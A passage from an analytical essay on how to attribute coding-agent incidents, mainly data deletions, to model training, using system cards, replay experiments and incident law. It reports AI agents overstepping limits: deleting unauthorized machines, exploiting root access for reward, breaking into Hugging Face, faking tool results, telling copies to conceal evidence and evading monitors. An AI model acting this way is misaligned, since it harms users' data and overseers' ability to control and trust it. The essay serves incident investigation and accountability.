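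OpenAI says it introduced this training because users' edits made destructive actions more likely. That identifies a trigger but doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. If the training hypothesis is right, it may have come from practising alone in a sandbox. An agent there rarely encounters anyone else's changes, so it might learn to treat unexpected ones as its own mistakes and undo them. But it could also have learned from human-written text to reset files.

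OpenAI built a test to measure the effect of the new training. It checks whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's. The table combines scores from three system cards, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work while undoing its own | Undoes its own work perfectly |
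|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 in April 2026, 0.88 in July | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Not reported | Not reported |

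The scores don't isolate the effect of the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex, the model for which OpenAI first reports these results, scored only 0.01 higher than its predecessor. Most of the improvement up to that point came earlier, possibly because earlier models had received similar training. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI combined that model's training with new harness instructions, so the improvement could have come from either.

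GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test, but on the harder one it preserved users' work less well than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI then trained its agents specifically to undo their own work while protecting a simulated user's. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the score for undoing work perfectly almost tripled, but the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Caution about one kind of loss therefore doesn't necessarily extend to another, and these results are only weak evidence of whether a model would check a folder before deleting it.

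Even a completely successful remedy would not show that training caused the original problem. Rewards could teach a model to stop resetting files even if it had picked up the habit from human-written text, or teach it to recognize someone else's edits if it had never learned to. The system cards show that later training had left the problem in place. That may be enough to hold a developer responsible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that training created the problem.

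A model can also score well because it has become better at hiding misbehavior. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This worry applies more to monitors that read a model's reasoning than to tests that compare the user's files before and after a session.

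### A rise that OpenAI could only partly explain

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 0.83 for avoiding destructive actions, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had evaluated and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, partly so the model could work more independently. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was tested with the instructions for this comparison, so their removal could account for some of the drop.

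The smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI notes that its larger models generally do better at finishing complex tasks without damaging the user's edits. This is some evidence that limited ability explains the damage, since models released together probably share much of their training.

OpenAI also ran a simulation that bears more directly on how often its models do serious damage. It took real internal coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from that point. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so no real data or systems were at risk. A monitor then rated the severity of the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

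GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored staff use of the model. (Vaughan's rates of destructive behaviour come from a preview version of this card.) In one of the real cases, a user authorized the model to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later wrote that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

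Because both models continued the same sessions, the simulation avoids the problem of users giving a newer model riskier work. But it may exaggerate the difference between the models. OpenAI identifies misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning trace, and in a separate test GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, so OpenAI may have missed more of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour. The simulated tools were also not perfectly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

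OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings partly caused the increase, and had noticed stronger effects when the system prompt emphasized persistence. It did not identify which rewards or tasks had made the model more persistent, or explain the rest of the increase, even though it had the weights, the logs and the training history. It was investigating the same kind of behaviour that users would soon report.

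A week after the card was published, Sottiaux discussed the home-directory deletions in a statement quoted by Willison, but he did not mention persistence. Later fixes may not reveal the cause either. According to 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, OpenAI told Codex to avoid reusing system environment variables, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and added safety training with reinforcement learning. If the deletions stopped after all three changes, that alone would not show which one had worked.

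### When breaking the rules earned reward

OpenAI's strongest published evidence that reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous behaviour comes from an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of them looked for ways to cheat instead, and ended up breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

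OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, as well as the test itself, for its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It used current models to search the reasoning traces of millions of past attempts and found that some tasks had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, copied the answer and earned the reward.

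Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the site didn't let users set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, and used them to overwrite a system setting that governs who has such control. It then changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. In one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack, such probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common as training went on.

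These findings support Willison's suspicion, voiced with little evidence, that reinforcement learning was important in this incident, but they do not prove it. A model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable agent will find more weaknesses even if its willingness to exploit them stays the same. OpenAI did not report a comparison run in which going out of bounds on these tasks was not rewarded.

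The test conditions also mattered a great deal. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board they had set up. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the normal Codex harness and system prompt. The weights stayed the same, so a habit from training would not have been enough to produce most of this behaviour without the unusual test conditions.

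The agents in OpenAI's examples earned reward by going out of bounds, whereas the training hypothesis usually concerns deletions that don't affect the reward. OpenAI's report is therefore good evidence that training can reinforce harmful shortcuts that work, but much weaker evidence that agents become careless merely because nothing in the sandbox is worth protecting. The case of the overwritten system setting comes closest to linking the two mechanisms, since the agent changed something outside its task and the training rewarded the result.

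### Reading motives from full transcripts

OpenAI also invited outside investigators to study the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

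The outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's own report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The transcripts fit the investigators' reading better, because the agents had worked out how to generate the flags days before the attack. The agents held off using the flags because they believed the scorer would check how they got them, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. It would have been hard to tell from the commands alone why agents that already had the answers kept looking.

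Full records allowed the investigators to reconstruct a motive that the actions alone would not have revealed, but with some uncertainty. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked tool results, although the examples the investigators found were small tests. The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

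Anthropic's experience shows the risk of relying too much on reasoning traces. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and wrote that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment in any of these cases. The models had received their usual safety training. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

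Anthropic withdrew its earlier confidence that Claude had believed what it was told, which would have made the break-ins innocent mistakes. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the September assessment, Anthropic reran the models from points in the transcripts, tested them with separate questions and analysed their internal activations. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

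The same problem affects the claim that an agent deleted a home directory by honest mistake. The agent may have written in its trace that the folder was temporary, but given too little weight to evidence that it wasn't. That would be closer to recklessness than to an innocent error, and a developer couldn't tell which it was from the trace alone.

Experiments on motives also have to rule out other explanations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model to believe that its grader prefers one style of code. If the model then writes in that style, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that the user prefers the style, or reading about the style may have made the model more likely to use it. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI gives the grader and another authority, such as the user, opposite preferences and checks which the model follows.

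### What the developers stand to gain

Developers can benefit commercially from different conclusions. The model looks better if a deletion resulted from a user's settings. A training fault that the company has found and fixed can also be good publicity, especially if the fault was harmless, like a fondness for goblins. OpenAI ends its account of the goblins by saying that the investigation produced new tools for fixing problems "at their root".

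Findings that embarrass the developer deserve more trust. OpenAI gained little by publishing that its flagship model took more severe actions than its predecessor, or that its training had rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds. Its interpretation of such findings warrants more caution. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also describes related behaviour becoming more common over months of training that did not involve the particular test.

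Outsiders can check very little of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their task did not include confirming its claims. The evidence about training therefore comes only from OpenAI, which chose which training runs to show and which parts of them.

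OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent investigation.

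METR wants such investigations to go further. It has called on companies to record serious incidents systematically and investigate how the motives behind them arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent METR investigation of its own incidents, initially for eight weeks, compared with the six days the OpenAI investigators had on site. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

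## The records and tests that could attribute an incident to training

To attribute a deletion to training, investigators need records of the session, ordinary use and the training itself. They also need tests, starting with a replay of the incident and ending with a second training run if the developer will pay for it.

### Who holds the records

The table assumes a coding agent that runs on the user's computer and calls a model on the developer's servers.

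| About | Record | Usual holder | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | Session log | User | What did the model read, write and run, and in what order? |
| The incident | Model version | Model developer | Which weights chose the command? |
| The incident | Harness version, with its system prompt and feature flags | Harness maker | What did the software add to the prompt, remove from it or fail to block? |
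| The incident | Permission settings | User or employer | Which controls should have stopped the command? |
| The incident | Sampling settings | Harness maker and model developer | How much would the model's choice vary between runs? |
| The incident | System state: files, variables, credentials | User and cloud provider | What did the names in the command refer to? |
| All use | Sessions per model version | Model developer | How often do destructive actions happen? |
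| All use | Comparable situations, where the agent could have deleted something valuable | Model developer and harness maker | How often does the agent check first? |
| All use | Near misses, where a control or a person stopped the deletion | Harness maker, employers and users | How often does the agent try? |
| The training | Checkpoints | Model developer | When did the behaviour appear? |
| The training | Practice environments | Model developer | Did they contain anything worth protecting? |
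| The training | Rewards | Model developer | Did hasty attempts score higher than careful ones? |
| The training | Change logs | Model developer | What else changed at the same time? |

Sampling settings control how the model picks its words. They include the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, and the seed, which fixes the random draws. A checkpoint here is a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through training.

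Many of these entries come from a table in which Ezell and colleagues match kinds of information to the causes they can help reveal. Reasoning traces and the model's actions can help reveal every kind of cause. User prompts help only with contextual factors, and change logs only with system factors, which include training. Even a complete set of a user's prompts therefore provides no direct evidence about training.

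Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, along with settings such as temperature and seed. They want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the harness. They also want developers to keep a change log for every model version that covers its training data, feedback and learning methods. Users often can't see the exact version, but they can pass on a session or conversation ID. OpenAI's feedback form accepts one, which lets the company find the matching logs.

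Their table covers single incidents, so it omits the records of ordinary use that a base rate requires. Near misses are especially likely to be left out. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of using several coding agents on a personal collection of notes and scripts, with a guard script that inspected each shell command before it ran. In logs from 74 Claude Code sessions, the script blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite shared history with a force push. No incident database would contain these blocked commands. But the script matched text patterns and also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, so someone would have to judge what each blocked command would have destroyed.

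If the developer kept the attempts from training, it can run a fairly easy check before any new experiment. It can find the attempts in which the agent deleted a folder without looking inside, and compare their rewards with those of more careful attempts at the same task. OpenAI made much the same comparison in the goblin case. A higher average reward for the hasty attempts would support the hypothesis that training caused the behaviour. Equal rewards would show only that training did not directly favour haste.

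### Replaying the incident

To replay an incident, the investigator uses disposable data to rebuild the files, variables, credentials and conversation as they were before the deletion. The investigator then runs the same model version from that point many times and counts how often it deletes the data.

If a replay starts just before the destructive command, the agent's mistaken reasoning is already in the prompt, and most copies will probably repeat the error. In Grigorev's case, such a replay would also miss the unpacking of the archive. It is better to start from several points and see where the rate of the destructive command jumps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly has the model choose one step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes.

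If the model often deletes data when the incident is reconstructed and rerun, it tends to make this mistake in this situation, but the rate doesn't show how much is due to the model's weights and how much to the situation. A low rate suggests that the original deletion was a rare chance outcome or that the reconstruction left something out.

Records of an agent's run can easily omit something needed to reproduce it. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email and music apps. With the original settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in messages about when a login expired. On database changes and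 test results alone, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them.

A replay may match the original run on every check and still differ from it. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two replays agreed with the original on all three measures. The researchers then ran the same short program in both, which logged out and tried to reuse an earlier login token. The token still worked in one replay but not in the other. The replays differed in the agent's variables and in a list of cancelled tokens, neither of which appeared in the database. A difference like that could determine whether a replayed deletion command succeeds.

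Comparing replays only with one another can also hide a fault. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original.

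That experiment shows that an investigator should compare at least one unaltered replay with the original log. It doesn't show how much such differences would change a model's behaviour, because a fixed program chose the actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on someone else's servers. The investigator would then have to compare rates over many runs.

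How many runs depends on how rare the deletion is. If each replay has probability p of ending in deletion, the probability of seeing at least one in n replays is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent takes an action in 1 of every 1,000 runs, about 3,000 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So 3,000 replays without a deletion suggest that the deletion rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Three replays without a deletion are weak evidence, because an agent that deletes data in 63% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of deleting nothing in all three.

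### Changing the instruction, the permissions and the harness

If the replay reproduces the deletion often enough to measure, the investigator can change one condition at a time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method for tuning the input a harness gives its model. The method keeps all the earlier steps fixed and edits only the model's input at one decision. Running the whole task again would take more compute and be harder to interpret, since two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

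To test whether the instruction was a cause, the investigator might replace "clean up old branches" with a request that names the local branches, or restore a prohibition that compaction had removed. If the deletions stop, the wording or the lost prohibition was a cause. If they continue even though the prompt clearly forbids them, ambiguity is no longer a good explanation, and a trained habit and limited ability both become more likely.

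An investigator replaying the incident should vary the agent's real permissions separately from the prompt's description of them, because in some harnesses changing the permissions also changes the prompt. A sandbox will prevent the loss, so the investigator should count attempted deletions. If the agent attempted the deletion in 30% of replays when the prompt mentioned full access and in 5% when it mentioned a sandbox, with the same real permissions in both, the description would be influencing the model's choice.

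An investigator can test the harness by running the same weights with a different harness version, or with a simple program that does little more than pass commands back and forth. A large fall in deletions would be evidence that the original harness contributed to them. Training could still be a cause, because a habit learned in training may appear only with a particular prompt, as OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggest.

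Each of these tests needs a control for the editing itself. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action in a recorded run, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with a placebo, in which the original action goes through the same procedure. The conversation and the files must also stay consistent with each other. If an investigator removed the archive from Grigorev's conversation but left the old state file in place, the agent would face a situation that could never have arisen. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting the replay before the event or changing the history and the state together.

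To distinguish a careless habit from a lack of knowledge, which none of these changes does, the investigator could pause copies of the agent just before the command and ask some of them what the command would delete. If most of those copies answer correctly but most of the others delete the data, the model can recognize the danger but usually doesn't check for it, which would favour a habit. If the copies answer wrongly, as the agent in the Wisp case might have done about the shadow database, lack of knowledge is the better explanation. The question itself may prompt more careful thought, so a correct answer shows that the model can work out what the command would delete, but not that it had already done so.

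### Five old failures on newer models

Comparing model versions in the same restored situation comes closer to training, because it changes the weights. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this on a small scale with five failures from the collection's history:

- An agent left outdated counts in the documentation.
- An agent quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed.
- An agent used a forbidden em-dash in a cover letter.
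- An agent ran a command that discards uncommitted changes, which wiped some notes.
- An agent greatly overestimated how long a task would take.

For each failure, the study used two copies of the files as they stood just before the fix, and added only the fix to one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy. The only failure that recurred was the outdated counts, for which the fix was an automatic check. They appeared in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

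The notes survived in all six runs of the destructive scenario. Each time, the agent inspected the changes, saved them to a separate file and finished the job without trying the dangerous command, which a guard script was set up to block.

The study can't establish why the destructive command did not recur. The original incidents involved Claude Opus models and another harness, Google's Antigravity, so Sonnet 5.5 may have been less likely to make the mistake. The rebuilt task may also have lacked some detail that triggered the original mistake. Three runs per copy would probably miss a failure that happens one time in ten.

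Other scenarios had more specific problems. A written ban on em-dashes remained in both copies, so the model still had a reason to avoid them. In the time-estimate scenario, the files were old but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked imminent. A rule about protecting deadlines then led Sonnet 5.5 to decline the task in all six runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests using a false clock in future replays.

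The study repeated only the em-dash and time-estimate scenarios on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 together used em-dashes in two of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together used them in none of 12. If all 24 letters were equally likely to contain em-dashes, the two that did would both come from the older models about a quarter of the time. The study did not replay the destructive command on an older model, so it offers no evidence that newer training removed that failure.

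A larger comparison could show that one version deletes data more often than another. If the harness and situation were the same, the difference would have to come from the weights or the way the developer serves them. But as with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

### Checkpoints and a second training run

A developer can narrow down the cause by testing checkpoints from just before and just after the suspected training stage on the same saved situations, in the same harness. If the later checkpoint deletes data more often, something in that stage raised the rate. Testing the checkpoints in between would show whether the rise was gradual and whether it began when the developer introduced a particular set of tasks.

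The earlier checkpoint may also be a weaker agent that rarely gets far enough in a task to delete anything. Testers can reduce this problem by starting both checkpoints at the point where the agent decides whether to run the destructive command, and by checking that each understands what the command would do.

The number of replays needed for each checkpoint is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

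Here p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Rates to tell apart | Replays per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 1 and 3 in 1,000 | 7,800 |
| 3 and 19 in 100,000, as in OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 67,000 |
| 1 and 3 in 100,000 | 785,000 |

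Rare deletions in ordinary sessions therefore take many runs to study, while a saved situation that often ends in deletion needs only a few dozen. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main runs cost about $3.55 and took ten minutes. At that price, the 15,600 runs for the second row would cost about $1,850, though long sessions would cost far more. The runs should also cover many different incidents, because thousands of replays of one deleted folder provide little evidence about other folders.

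Even a clear rise in deletions between checkpoints doesn't show that the lack of a penalty for deletion caused it. To test that, the developer would train the earlier checkpoint in two separate runs. One would repeat the usual tasks and rewards. The other would add files that belong to someone else and take away reward when the agent destroys them. The hypothetical rates below are deletions per 1,000 replays.

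| Before the stage | After the usual training | After training with a cost | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | The usual training raised the rate, and a cost would have prevented the rise |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | The tendency was already there, and a cost would have reduced it |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | The usual training raised the rate, but this cost did not prevent the rise |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | There is no sign that this stage or the cost affected the rate |

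Only the first row fully supports the usual training hypothesis. In the second, the developer's fault was failing to correct the tendency. In the third, another part of the training may be responsible, or the penalty may have covered the wrong files. Under the earlier assumptions, the first row's rates would give a two-thirds probability that a given deletion would not have happened if training had included the missing penalty.

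The developer would also have to check that the more careful model still finishes its tasks and deletes things when it should, because a model that never deletes anything would do well on this test.

Two training runs can also differ by chance. Ten thousand replays measure those two models precisely, but they don't show that a third run would turn out the same way, so the developer should repeat each kind of training with different random seeds. This may be too expensive for a leading model. Repeating only the last stage, or using a smaller model, would cost less, but the result might not hold for the full training of the leading model.

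### What the law requires

The American state laws would rarely require a report of an ordinary deletion. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

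Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law includes intangible property, so lost data might count toward the $1 billion, but none of the deletions described here approaches that amount. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify if this materially increases a catastrophic risk, but Replit's agent misinformed a user rather than its developer.

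The reporting form must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include the model version, a log or a cause.

New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, uses the same definition and requires the same four items, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Both states require developers to keep, for five years, any information they redact from the safety documents they must publish. That rule does not cover session logs, checkpoints or records of rewards.

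The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the definition includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to "serious harm to property or the environment". The loss of a company's production database might qualify if regulators treat data as property, but a wiped personal folder probably would not. DLA Piper notes that businesses have criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

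The reporting duty that applies depends on the product. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems used in areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so a general coding agent would usually fall outside it. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the Article 73 duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

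Article 55 is more relevant because it requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Under the Code, a report must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

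Developers can choose to comply without following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2026. Ezell and colleagues, writing about a draft of the code, noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root cause analysis. An analysis could therefore stop at the permission settings without examining the training.

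A user's log may disappear before the final report is due, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI delete logs after 30 days by default. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is worried about this kind of loss and wants providers to document relevant information before any incident occurs.

### Objections to keeping and sharing records

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing logs, which can contain passwords, personal files and other people's messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for reports and complete ones for investigators. But redaction can remove evidence. For example, the folder name "tax records" gives an agent a reason to stop, and readers can't see that reason if the name is changed to "folder 1". Replacing names with realistic invented ones is better than blacking them out, and someone with the original log should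 check that agents given the altered version delete data about as often. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept the repository and transcripts private but published counts, and offers other researchers an anonymized list of the failures.

Developers could publish much of the evidence without revealing their training tasks and rewards, which they can reasonably claim are trade secrets. For example, a developer could publish the deletion rates at two checkpoints, the number of replays and a general description of what changed between them. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's choice of checkpoints and situations, so an independent investigator should choose both before seeing any results. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access to models for this purpose, on site if necessary, but warn that there are few ways to turn a private analysis into public accountability.

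Session logs are mostly text and cheap to store, while copies of disks and checkpoints are large and cost much more. A developer can often rebuild the situation with dummy contents from a list of the files, their sizes and dates, and the links between folders, without a copy of the whole disk. The developer could also keep only the checkpoints from before and after each major training stage. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for a limited time by default, and longer when an incident needs investigation. This doesn't help when a customer's contract prevents the developer from storing anything, in which case the customer may have the only copy.

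Incidents involving retired models are the hardest to attribute. Once a developer stops offering a model, users can no longer replay the incident on it, and a successor that behaves well doesn't show why the old model failed. The developer can keep the weights for investigations without offering the model to the public. If it deletes them, investigators may still find evidence of a permission fault or a misleading instruction in the surviving records, but they can no longer run the replay and checkpoint tests.

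### A report template

A user should first copy the session log, then fill in the form before asking the agent to explain its actions. If the user doesn't know an answer, "unknown" is still useful. The user should remove passwords and other people's data before sharing the report.

| Item | What to enter | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the loss happened, with the time zone, and when you noticed it | |
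| Session | Session or conversation ID, and where you saved the log | |
| Software | Agent's name and version, and your operating system | |
| Model | Exact name and version shown, and whether the agent could switch models | |
| Permissions | Sandbox, approval rules and credentials in force, and how you checked them | |
| Request | Your original instruction, word for word | |
| Prohibitions | Anything you told the agent not to do, word for word, and whether the harness later shortened the conversation | |
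| State before | Relevant files, links, variables and backups, and any misleading names | |
| First error | Earliest failed command or wrong assumption in the log | |
| Destructive command | The command and its output, and what the agent wrote just before it | |
| Approval | Whether you, a saved rule or nobody approved the command | |
| Loss | What disappeared, how you know, and what you recovered | |
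| Agent's explanation | Its exact words and the exact question you asked | |
| Replays | Number of attempts, number that ended in deletion, and the model version used | |
| Similar sessions | Roughly how many similar tasks went well, and any near misses | |
| Outside checks | Who else has examined the log or confirmed the loss | |
| Evidence about training | Results from the developer's checkpoints or training records, otherwise "none" | |
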